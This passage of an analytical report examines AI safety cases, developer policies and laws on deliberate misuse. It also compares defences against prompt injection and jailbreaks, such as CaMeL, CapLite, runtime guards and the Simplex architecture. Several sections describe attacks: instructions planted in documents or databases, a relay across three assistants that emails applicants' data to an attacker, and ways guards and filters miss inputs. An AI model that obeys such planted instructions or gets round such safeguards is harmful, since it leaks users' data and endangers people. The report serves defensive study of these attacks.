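These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic promises less for itself. It recommends a higher standard of protection against the well-resourced teams in the second row than against the attackers in the first. For its own models, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as those in the first row to a wider range of uses. It expects to keep meeting the first row's standard, but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who continually adapt. Hacking has no row of its own, although OpenAI treats it as one of the most serious risks, so companies differ on which malicious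 users they count.

Anthropic also says that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so its policy has no equivalent of T. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it estimates the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must acknowledge significant absolute risk in these reports even when other companies' models make its contribution relatively small, which partly addresses the baseline problem. The chief executive and one other officer make the final decision, but the board and an independent trust must also approve it if it relies heavily on the comparison with other companies.

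### When would a company hold a model back?

Anthropic's first policy was stricter than its current one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped this approach in February 2026, arguing that less careful developers would take the lead if it paused alone. Under version 3.4, if Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument for the model's safety. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

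Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company can evidently hold models back without a numerical threshold, but a threshold would let outsiders predict such a decision and notice if the company failed to make it.

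In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that whether someone can misuse a model depends on which safeguards its developers use and how they test them. The safeguards also have to be switched on. Clymer and colleagues include a claim that they will stay in place, and support it with the developer's commitments and the judgement that no outsider is likely to remove the safeguards.

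Anthropic's experience shows how that claim can fail without an outsider. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters were off for 11 months and that the company downgraded its February verdict after finding the gap. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so this doesn't mean that 133 million dangerous conversations took place. But no red team would have found the gap by attacking only the public product.

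### What monitoring can prove

Developers also watch for misuse after release. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes cases the company has detected, in which attackers typically combined AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts. Some used different companies' models for different parts of an operation, so each developer may see only a fragment that looks harmless.

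Such reports are good evidence that certain kinds of misuse happen, but much weaker evidence of how much misuse there is. Suppose a developer catches 50 would-be poisoners in a year. If its monitoring detects 90% of all such users, it has missed about six, but if it detects 10%, it has missed 450. Better monitoring would also raise the count even if the number of would-be poisoners stayed the same.

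According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic tried to improve its red-team tests by building an automated red team, which it compared with the bug bounties for its biological weapons filters. These bounties reward outsiders for finding jailbreaks. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of matching or exceeding the participants' combined results. This supports the claim that testers are at least as capable as novices. It is weaker evidence about states with large teams, which Anthropic had given as a reason to keep improving, and no evidence about patience, to which the calculation above was most sensitive.

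### The safety engineers' objections

Bloomfield and Rushby think the companies define the system too narrowly. They argue that hazards arise where a model is used, and that aviation authorities certify aircraft and engines but never software by itself for the same reason. They criticise the international commitments that developers made in Seoul in 2024 for concentrating on malicious users and existential risks. They also say that red teaming and similar tests give "very low confidence", and they compare retraining a model to fix what the tests find to a fox guarding a henhouse.

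The point about confidence is strong because, in the example of Clymer and colleagues, "expert assessment" is the only evidence that the harmful requests are representative and that the model's parameters are cautious. The fox comparison fits less well for a developer that also bans accounts and uses separate filters, although the filters may share the main model's blind spots.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that developers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the practice. In established industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Frontier developers mostly start their safety cases with a finished model and check whether anyone can find a problem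 with it. Feakins and colleagues argue that if developers adopt none of the older methods, they can't cite the success of those methods as a reason to trust their own cases.

Their criticism is mainly of earlier frameworks and templates, and some of it doesn't fit the 2025 example, where testing continues after release. But that example starts with a model that is already capable of helping an attacker. Safety engineers would first ask whether they could remove the hazard, perhaps by leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

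In the poisoning example, if such filtering meant that the unprotected model cut the work to only 25 weeks instead of 10, a universal jailbreak would eventually lead to about 16 expected deaths a year instead of 125. Clymer and colleagues mention filtering in an appendix but call its effectiveness an open question, since much dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses.

Feakins and colleagues also suggest that developers' capability levels could come to work like safety integrity levels (SILs), backed by an industry standard. The analogy is limited because a SIL sets a target for the rate of dangerous failures, whereas a capability level describes what a model can do and requires certain safeguards. Anthropic has also moved away from fixed levels and now asks for a strong argument in each case. This is closer to how British safety regulators work, but it leaves much more to the reviewer's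 judgement.

### The developers' side

Developers can reply that they don't know which products their customers will build. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, and agree that considering the worst cases is a plausible approach. Developers can start with misuse because they can describe an attacker and a weapon without knowing every product. Bloomfield and Rushby mainly object that nobody has explained how the companies chose these worst cases.

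Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, add that traditional safety cases rely on precise specifications and predictable behaviour. Developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, and sometimes after releasing it, so a case written at the design stage would have to omit much of its argument. This explains why developers rely heavily on late tests, but it doesn't excuse them from recording earlier decisions, such as what they put in the training data.

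The older safety-case tradition has its own weaknesses. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that critics have found little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible. They also cite the official review into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, which showed how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Critics of frontier developers have therefore shown that the developers depart from established practice, but not how much less safe this makes their models.

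### Is this co-assurance?

Clymer and colleagues connect safety and security more closely in one respect than the plant's linked arguments do, because their formula for expected deaths includes the time an attacker needs to defeat the safeguards. If the red team finds a faster jailbreak, the safety estimate changes without safety and security teams having to coordinate.

Feakins and colleagues would be uneasy about combining safety and security in this way. They note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, and say that the idea of a "national security safety case" would surprise safety engineers. That surprise is a weak objection when the product could cause mass deaths mainly through an attacker's success. But the integration goes only one way. Co-assurance also includes examining how security measures affect safety, and the formula leaves out harm to a nurse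 whose urgent question a filter blocks, or to a user in despair whose account the developer suspends.

It also leaves out people who come to harm without any attacker. Habli and colleagues propose connecting the argument about a model's dangerous capabilities to arguments about the system that contains it and the people it affects. They point out that even a model that could help someone make a weapon does no harm until a person with the motive and the means uses it. The same reasoning applies to users without a harmful motive, so an analyst who looks only for such motives will miss the student who tries a poison recipe out of boredom and Allan Brooks, who, by his lawyers' account, came to harm through a conversation about pi.

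These omitted risks can be larger than the risk the safety case covers. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when a widely used system repeats them on a vast scale. Suppose the chat assistant has 10 million users, and each year one in a million dies as a result of ordinary, well-meant use. That is ten deaths, compared with the 5.9 that poisoners add in the example. The developer could halve the poisoning deaths with better filters and truthfully report the improvement, while its safety case still omitted the ten deaths from ordinary use.

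## Can system design restore the separation?

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) distinguish "safe AI", where engineers try to make the model itself trustworthy, from "safe use of AI", where engineers treat the model as an untrusted component and rely on simpler parts around it. They think frontier developers have the wrong target when they try to show that a model and its safeguards are safe enough to release. Engineers cannot assure a large model the way they assure a flight control program, but they can assure a simpler part, such as a program that compares two numbers.

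If this approach works, the old division of labour could return. The safety team would make its claims about the simple parts, the security team would protect those parts from tampering, and neither would have to predict what a user might get the model to do.

### Guards and safe envelopes

A guard checks another component's actions while the system runs and intervenes when an action breaks a rule. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI-controlled unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a fixed block of airspace, called the safe envelope. A conventional navigation system can locate the aircraft, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the edge. The aircraft then stays inside the envelope whatever the AI does, as long as both systems work.

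Against an attacker, confidence that a guard has no design faults is more useful than a low failure rate, because a guard without design faults works on every input. If engineers are 99.9% confident that the guard has none, an attacker who completely controls the model has at most a 0.1% chance of finding one, no matter how many times they try.

But a guard also needs information about its surroundings. A self-driving car's guard has to locate pedestrians, which usually requires machine learning. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking with a bicycle. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other objects, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that used the same classifications would have had the same problem. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore reserve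 the term "assuredly guarded" for systems whose guards use no AI.

Such guards tend to be crude. One that can only brake hard will sometimes do so for a cardboard box. Nuclear plants use layers to reduce unnecessary interventions. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system brings it back when it drifts, and the safety claim depends on a shutdown system. The control and limitation systems don't have to be perfect, because they serve to make expensive shutdowns rare. Engineers can also simplify the task, for example by giving a driverless shuttle its own isolated track. Its guard then doesn't need to recognise pedestrians, but the shuttle can't leave the track.

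### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, pairs a complex controller with a simple, verified one. The complex controller operates until the system approaches an unsafe state, when the simple one takes over. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a version of this arrangement always chooses a safe action if the safety check approves only safe actions, the system starts in a safe state, and from every safe state the simple controller has an action that leads to another safe state.

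The last assumption determines how early the simple controller has to take over. If a reactor can warm by another 5 °C after its heater stops, a controller that must keep it below 80 °C has to act by 75 °C. The plant therefore can't operate between 75 °C and 80 °C, even when the complex controller is working perfectly.

Bansal and colleagues measured a similar loss with a simulated car whose learned software failed to detect an obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unguarded car hit it in every run, and the guarded cars never did. When it was in a neighbouring lane and posed no danger, the unguarded car finished all ten runs, but a car with a plain safety layer finished only one, because it kept stopping for the obstacle.

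They then let the safety layer use the learned software's estimate of the lane positions, and the car finished seven of ten runs. The proof permits this because lane detection is independent of obstacle detection. It rules out using any learned component that feeds the obstacle detector, since one fault could then cause errors in both the detector and the safety layer. The proof also assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors, so it doesn't cover a person who steps into the road or someone who tampers with a sensor.

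### Limits on permissions

Engineers can also limit what a model can do. If the plant assistant's account can't edit the batch record, no conversation can make the assistant edit it. This holds as long as ordinary software enforces the limit and the model can't change its own permissions. The limit doesn't prevent the misuse of permitted actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an assistant allowed to send email can still put confidential data in a plausible message.

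A stricter approach is to withdraw permissions when the model reads something untrusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) studies assistants that follow a plan fixed in advance and gives computer-checked proofs about when planted instructions can leak a user's data. If software permanently revokes every tool that a planted instruction could call, and does so no later than the first untrusted document, the instruction reveals nothing beyond what the plan itself would have revealed. The proof assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single call. It covers information leaks but not other harmful actions, so it wouldn't be enough for a reactor.

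The drawback is that an assistant can't reply to an email it has read if it loses the ability to send. Dongol notes that a monitor that refuses every call would pass the security test, so engineers have to check separately that the assistant still does its job.

Human approval can keep a tool available, but each approval should cover only a specific action. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, and a planted instruction uses that approval to send private data before the reply goes out. This attack fails if the approval covers only that exact reply. The plant supervisor's tap should likewise approve a particular temperature for a particular reactor, not just the assistant's next request.

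### Fixing the plan before reading the data

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, a more flexible design that uses two language models to separate instructions from data. Willison (2025) describes it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads the untrusted documents but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks each action against security policies.

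Suppose a technician asks the plant assistant to find the catalyst temperature in a supplier's data sheet and request it. The privileged model writes a program that opens the file, has the quarantined model extract the temperature, and submits the request. A sentence in the file telling the assistant to email the recipe to a competitor would have no effect, because the program has no step for sending email. But a sentence that falsely gives the temperature as 95 °C would still succeed, because the program uses whatever number the file contains. To stop it, somebody has to write a policy, for example that a temperature from a supplier's file must match the batch record.

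CaMeL also requires people to write and maintain such policies. Willison warns that if the policies send users too many questions, people will start to approve everything. The measured drawback is mostly unfinished tasks. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL on 15 mostly small models with publicly available weights. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks the models completed fell from 59.4% to 24.9%, partly because many of the programs they wrote didn't run. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks and completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, whereas a design that let the model choose each step as it went completed 59.

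Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on tasks in managing industrial equipment, which resemble the plant assistant's work. CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest. Most failures happened because the assistant had to see some data before it was clear that another step was needed, and by then the program was already fixed.

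In several of these tasks, the assistant asked for data about one machine or period and received data about another, but the program kept running. At a chemical plant, this would be a safety problem made worse by a security measure.

The drawbacks also grow as tasks become less predictable. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested assistants that operate a computer through its screen, and found that planning accounted for most of CaMeL's cost because the plan had to cover many possible situations. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared several defences on an older set of tasks and a new set that required more adaptation. Undefended GPT-4o did about equally well on both, but with defences it did far worse on the new tasks.

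Plants could avoid some of the work by having a model write the security rules. Xu and colleagues tested this with Progent, and the rules let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. Their own design, CapLite, instead uses fixed rules that allow a change only if the user's request states, or the user confirms, every value that determines whom or what the change affects. With CapLite, no attack succeeded, but the models completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks.

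Connecting several protected assistants can also break the guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. One assistant read the database, and a second summarised the result and included the summary in a request to a third. The third treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Sending instructions and data through separate channels prevented this in their tests.

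All these designs trust the user, so although they guard against malicious documents, they don't protect the plant from a malicious technician. Under CapLite's rule, a request for 95 °C could go through if he typed the number himself. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about fixed plans in general, which don't stop malicious instructions in the user's own message.

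### The plant assistant behind a guard

A guard on the reactor can work without relying on the technician, the supplier or the supervisor to be trustworthy. Suppose the program described in the plant's assurance case checks settings that people type by hand, as well as rejecting requests above the limit in the batch record. The assistant can't write to the program, the record or the shutdown function. The program also rejects all the assistant's requests while the shutdown function is out of service, so nobody can delay an attack until a maintenance day.

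Now assume the worst about everything else. Somebody is always trying to overheat the reactor, the assistant always does what he wants, and the supervisor always approves. If the program's hardware fails dangerously once in 100 years, the reactor overheats soon afterwards, the shutdown function responds, and engineers find the fault. With the shutdown function failing on 0.002 of demands, accidents from this cause happen at a rate of

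0.01 per year × 0.002 = 0.00002 per year, or once in 50,000 years

Without the program, honest errors alone caused an accident once in 2,500 years, and nobody could estimate how often manipulation would cause one. The new figure covers both and does not depend on estimating the number of attackers or how persuasive they are. It holds only if the program has no design faults, the batch record is correct and nobody can tamper with the equipment. Safety and security engineers already know how to support these claims separately.

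The three conditions for separate assurance hold again for this hazard. An attacker has to cross a boundary to change the limit, the program has one defined function, and it works for any mixture of requests. The drawback is that engineers have to update the record before a legitimate trial at a higher temperature. The plant would lose the benefit if someone later tried to save time by letting the assistant edit batch records.

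The guard deals with an action hazard, where the system causes harm through a tool or machine. The assistant can also cause harm through what it tells people, which is a content hazard. For example, a technician may ask whether he can clean a tank with bleach. If the tank still contains acid, the bleach will release chlorine gas. The assistant might say yes because of an honest error or a planted document, and the technician would then pour in the bleach by hand.

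Several hazards remain after the plant has installed the temperature guard:

| Remaining hazard | What a simple check could do |
|---|---|
| A technician follows false advice to put bleach in a tank that contains acid | Keep the inlet locked until a sensor shows that the acid is gone |
| The assistant convinces staff that a real alarm is a sensor fault | Shut the process down automatically, whatever the staff believe |
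| Two permitted settings are dangerous together, such as a high temperature and a low coolant flow | Check the combination, if engineers have worked out which ones are safe |
| A permitted temperature ruins the batch | Compare it with the recipe as well as the safety limit |
| The guard rejects so many requests that staff want to bypass it | Record every bypass and alert a manager |

The checks for the bleach and the alarm control the equipment that the person would use to act on the false advice, not the advice itself. This is often possible at a plant, where dangerous actions tend to involve valves, tanks and heaters. It is harder when a technician carries a bucket to an open drain. In that case, the plant still has to rely on training, warning labels and the quality of the assistant's answers.

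### The public chat assistant

A guard for the chat assistant would have to judge each answer before the user sees it, and no simple measurement separates a dangerous answer from a safe one. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a model asked to rewrite some text. A guard may be unable to tell whether the user is a student plagiarising or somebody who wants help with a foreign language.

The assumptions behind the Simplex architecture also fail here. The architecture needs a check that never approves an unsafe answer, and nobody knows how to write one for questions about poisons. It also needs a fallback that is always safe. Refusing to answer is safe when the user is a poisoner, but it may be dangerous for a nurse with an urgent question or for a user in despair.

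Checking whether an answer is correct doesn't help either. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that software can test some model outputs, such as plans and code, without knowing how the model arrived at them. Such tests are useful when the danger is a mistake, but a working exploit or a working recipe for poison is harmful because it is correct.

Developers therefore use learned filters as guards. Such barriers tend to miss the same inputs, which Bansal and colleagues' rule about shared information helps explain. If a filter reads the same conversation as the model, it also reads the wording that misled the model. A filter that reads only the answer is less exposed, but the user can still influence the answer by asking for a scene from a novel. Safeguards inside the model are even less independent. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that these can help, but say that nobody can assure the benefit.

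Learned guards can also make a system less useful. In *CT0* (2026), one guard cut successful attacks on a tool-using assistant from 16 to 4 out of 64, but the assistant also completed fewer ordinary tasks, down from 23 to 13 out of 32. The attacks were fixed, so an adaptive user might have succeeded more often. Willison argues that even a filter that catches 99% of attacks is inadequate, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. That standard is too strict for a developer who wants to reduce casual misuse, but it is right for one who wants to claim that a harmful answer can't reach the user.

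A developer can get a real guarantee by not letting the model write free text. In the simplest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the model only chooses from a list of predefined actions, such as sending a customer a link to his last order. If the replies are fixed too, staff can review every one in advance. A user may still get the wrong reply, but he can't get a poison recipe, because the list doesn't contain one. The restriction also prevents the system from helping with legitimate requests outside the list, such as questions about a tax return or chemistry homework.

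As a rule, engineers can restore the separation for hazards that a simple check can recognise, but the system becomes less general as a result. One product can have both hazards that such a check can recognise and hazards that it can't. If the chat assistant can also make purchases, for example, its developer can enforce a spending limit with a few lines of ordinary code, but the assistant's answers about poisons still depend on training and learned filters.

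For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby go too far in concluding that engineers should "stop trying to align AI models". Their alternative works well for the reactor but can offer only weak assurance for the chat assistant's answers. Training can also achieve a lot. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 without CaMeL and found that none of 949 planted instructions succeeded, while the model completed 86.6% of ordinary tasks. They warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed.

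## What do AI standards and laws require about deliberate misuse?

The plant's engineers decide whether to put a guard between the assistant and the reactor, and the chat assistant's developer decides how much to train it against jailbreaks. Standards and laws limit these decisions, or soon will. Some apply in December 2026, some take effect in 2027 or 2028, and some are only advisory. In the cases of the manipulative technician and the poisoner, the main questions are whether a text covers deliberate action by an authorised user, who has to analyse that action, and what evidence they have to produce.

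### Standards for safety equipment

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 remains current until its successor appears, probably in early 2027. It lists only one AI technique, fault correction, and advises against using it at SIL 2 and above.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultants' report for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), lists two newer publications, both from 2024, that deal with AI directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469, on functional safety and AI in general, discusses malicious inputs, but as a technical report it sets no requirements, so nobody has to analyse them. Its committee intends a successor series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to supply requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, causes that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 already divide between them. It leaves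 attacks to ISO/SAE 21434.

IEC TS 63074, *Safety of machinery* (February 2023), explains which parts of the IEC 62443 security series matter for a machine's safety controls. It focuses on intentional malicious actions, but excludes intentional changes to hardware, such as rewiring, and foreseeable misuse by physical manipulation, such as bypassing a safety device. It therefore doesn't cover a worker who tapes down the switch on a machine's guard door.

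ISO 14119 covers the worker who defeats an interlock. It tells designers how to make interlocks harder and less tempting to defeat. No equivalent standard covers a technician who gets round a safeguard by talking to the AI assistant. IEC TS 63074 could cover him if his purpose is malicious, because he isn't physically manipulating anything. But its countermeasures, which include authentication, control of privileges, network design and rules for portable devices, mostly determine who can reach the controls and what they may do. They wouldn't stop an authenticated technician from persuading the assistant to misuse a privilege it needs.

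### Vehicles and machines

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for selling a vehicle. In the European Union, it has applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The manufacturer must assess the risks, test its countermeasures, show the results to an approval authority, and report at least once a year on the attacks it has seen.

An annex to the regulation lists threats that the manufacturer must consider, including some from people with legitimate access. Employees may abuse their privileges, attackers may trick owners or mechanics into helping them, and someone may falsify the mileage, which usually benefits the car's owner. The manufacturer must also consider other relevant risks, so it would have difficulty arguing that the regulation doesn't cover a voice assistant that drivers can talk into switching off a warning.

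The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must record interventions in that software, whether legitimate or not. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties.

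The first of these rules applies regardless of motive, so the safety and security teams can both use the records it requires. But the manipulative technician doesn't corrupt anything, because talking to the assistant leaves its program unchanged, and a log of software changes would be empty. It is also debatable whether he is a third party if he works for the machine's owner. Manufacturers must separately consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which fits him better, though that duty includes nothing specific to language models.

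Machines with AI safety components were going to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and removed these machines from most of the AI Act. Articles 2 and 3 of the new regulation move the protection to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has to add matching requirements there, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, machine builders have general duties on corruption and malicious third parties, but no binding machinery rules written for the weaknesses of learned components.

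### The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

Apart from its bans, the AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring, education and law enforcement, and some safety components of regulated products. These duties were due to start in August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties were delayed mainly because the technical standards that companies need to demonstrate compliance weren't ready.

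It is unclear whether the plant assistant would be high-risk. Under the Omnibus, AI used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance is not a safety component, but AI whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety is one. The rules apply to a safety component only if it belongs to a product that needs an outside safety assessment under one of the listed laws, or has one of the listed uses. If the assistant meets that condition, its builder might still argue that it has not malfunctioned when it obeys a planted sentence, since every part worked as designed. Whether the law applies would then depend partly on whether such an event is classed as a fault or an attack. A guard on the reactor's temperature would strengthen the builder's case, because wrong requests would no longer endanger anyone.

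If the assistant is high-risk, the provider (the company that puts it on the market under its name) has to manage the risks throughout the assistant's life. Under Article 9 of the rules as amended in July, which Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, the provider must evaluate risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act's definition of such misuse, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* reproduces, resembles the one safety engineers use, but unlike ISO 21448, the Act does not exclude deliberate abuse. A technician who is behind schedule and pushes for a hotter batch seems to fit the Act's definition well.

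The EU AI Act is not entirely clear about what a provider must do about deliberate misuse. One clause of Article 9 calls for measures against the risks found under intended use and doesn't mention misuse. A later paragraph of the article requires the provider to reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" in the whole process, and Article 14 says that human oversight must also address foreseeable misuse. Together, these provisions support a duty to act, but a provider could read them more narrowly.

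The required tests are a bigger problem. Providers must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. Engineers use this kind of reliability test for a reactor's shutdown function, so a system could pass it and still fail against someone who keeps trying to make it fail. Providers may also test with people who try to manipulate the system, but the clause on thresholds doesn't require it.

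Article 15 of the EU AI Act treats errors and attacks separately. One paragraph requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. The next requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance (European Commission, *Article 15*). Machine learning researchers, by contrast, use "robustness" for resistance to unwanted changes in a model's outputs, whether or not the cause is adversarial, according to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

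A lawyer could argue that the technician is authorised because he has a login, or that he is unauthorised because nobody allowed him to change the assistant's outputs. The same paragraph supports the second argument because it also mentions defences against inputs designed to make a model err, without specifying who writes them. But it requires those defences only "where appropriate", and the provider is the first to judge whether they are.

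### A ban that covers circumvention

The clearest European rule on adaptive users is the Omnibus ban on AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban started to apply on 2 December 2026. A provider breaks it if the system is intended to generate such material, or if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification.

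According to the explanatory recitals, the provider must account for foreseeable attempts to get round those safeguards. If users succeed, the provider should correct the problem. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering, and detecting abuse.

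On these terms, the provider is still responsible for its safeguards when a user jailbreaks its system. The user has also broken the law if he uses the system professionally for this purpose. The limit on "significant technical modification" is sensible as well, because it distinguishes rewording a prompt from downloading a model and retraining it.

Lawmakers could be this strict partly because they could define the forbidden output. They devote much of a long recital to the definition, which excludes cartoons, medical images and virtual clothing try-ons. The ban doesn't cover dangerous answers about poisons, which are much harder to define.

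### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The developer of the public chat assistant has other duties if its model is among the most capable. The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires developers of such models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect them from theft and intrusion. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

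Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, although the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may choose another method. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the code's approach to systemic risk. Its chairs drafted it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the systemic-risk duties.

The chapter treats jailbreaks as a safety matter. It requires safety measures to be robust "under adversarial pressure" and gives jailbreaking as one example. Its security commitment covers theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. A developer that sells a high-risk system built on its own model may therefore have to report the same jailbreak test as evidence of cybersecurity under Article 15 and as evidence of safety under the code.

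The required evidence suits the threat from adaptive users much better than the thresholds in Article 9 do. Evaluators must be at least as good at getting results from the model as the people likely to misuse it. They must also consider whether anyone has already circumvented the safeguards and how likely the safeguards are to weaken. For most systemic risks, the chapter suggests at least 20 working days for an evaluation. Qualified outside evaluators must take part unless the developer can't find any or the model is similar to one already judged safe.

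The developer then sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin in case safeguards are circumvented. The report must also state the conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. These conditions resemble the defeaters in an assurance case, except that the developer has to disclose them to a regulator. The developer has to update the report if something materially undermines the justification, and usually at least every six months for its most capable models.

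The code describes attackers who try to steal a model more precisely than those who try to jailbreak it. Security must withstand an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals who start without access and spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. This amounts to a design basis threat, though the code doesn't use the term. For misuse, each developer must work out which attackers matter in each scenario. This is reasonable because a novice poisoner and a state laboratory require different tests, but it makes companies' results hard to compare.

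The code also covers only systemic risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, large-scale hacking, mass manipulation and loss of human control. Poisoning one relative with a recipe from the chat assistant would probably not qualify. But developers have to consider public mental health when they look for systemic risks, so they could identify harm like that alleged by Allan Brooks if it were widespread.

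### Guidance from safety bodies

British engineers have professional guidance but no equivalent of the AI Act. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), published by the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body, arranges the work under ten "pillars of assurance". Hazard analysis and security are separate pillars, and the guidance says that a safety case must consider how the pillars interact. It also says that AI should be used only in the environments and contexts in which it has been validated. This is good advice about where a plant should install the assistant, but an adaptive user in the control room can still create a context in which nobody has validated it.

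The IET acknowledges that there is no consensus on good practice and that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law. It says that where standards are missing, companies can argue for safety from first principles, but should be cautious if the consequences could be severe.

In its 2026 report to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Adelard advises the nuclear industry to examine the whole system before focusing on the AI component. It warns that missing specifications and opaque decisions make hazard analysis very difficult, and that testing has limits. It is mainly concerned with unreliable AI rather than hostile operators. In an earlier project with ONR, Adelard prepared example safety, security and environment cases for the same AI systems, so the regulator has at least tried considering the three kinds of case together. The 2026 report is only advice to ONR and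 creates no duties for plant owners.

### What the rules cover together

| Text | Position in December 2026 | Deliberate misuse by an authorised user | Who analyses it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition current | Covered as a source of hazards | Safety engineers | Hazard analysis; threat analysis only recommended |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published 2024 | Malicious inputs discussed | Nobody named | None required |
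| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | Left to other standards | Carmaker | Argument about errors and limits of the AI |
| IEC TS 63074 | Published 2023 | Covered if malicious and not physical | Designers of the machine and its controls | Security risk assessment, checks on countermeasures |
| UN Regulation 155 | Applies | Several cases listed | Carmaker | Risk assessment, tests, yearly reports |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Covered if he corrupts software or data; otherwise as foreseeable misuse | Manufacturer | Technical file, records of interventions |
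| AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Covered as foreseeable misuse; unclear under cybersecurity | Provider | Risk file, tests against thresholds for intended use |
| AI Act, banned images | Applies since 2 December 2026 | Covered, including circumvention | Provider | Safeguards that demonstrably work |
| Code of practice | Voluntary; the duties behind it apply | Covered for systemic risks | Model developer | Adversarial tests, usually with outsiders, and a Model Report |

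Most of these texts cover some deliberate misuse by authorised users, but they require the best evidence only for the largest harms and for two kinds of image. The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet and may never apply to the plant where the technician wants 95 °C, and their testing clause concentrates on intended use. None of the AI rules in the table clearly requires a developer to measure how hard it is for the man who poisons one person to get the recipe. A court might still hold the developer liable afterwards, but that wouldn't produce any test results beforehand.

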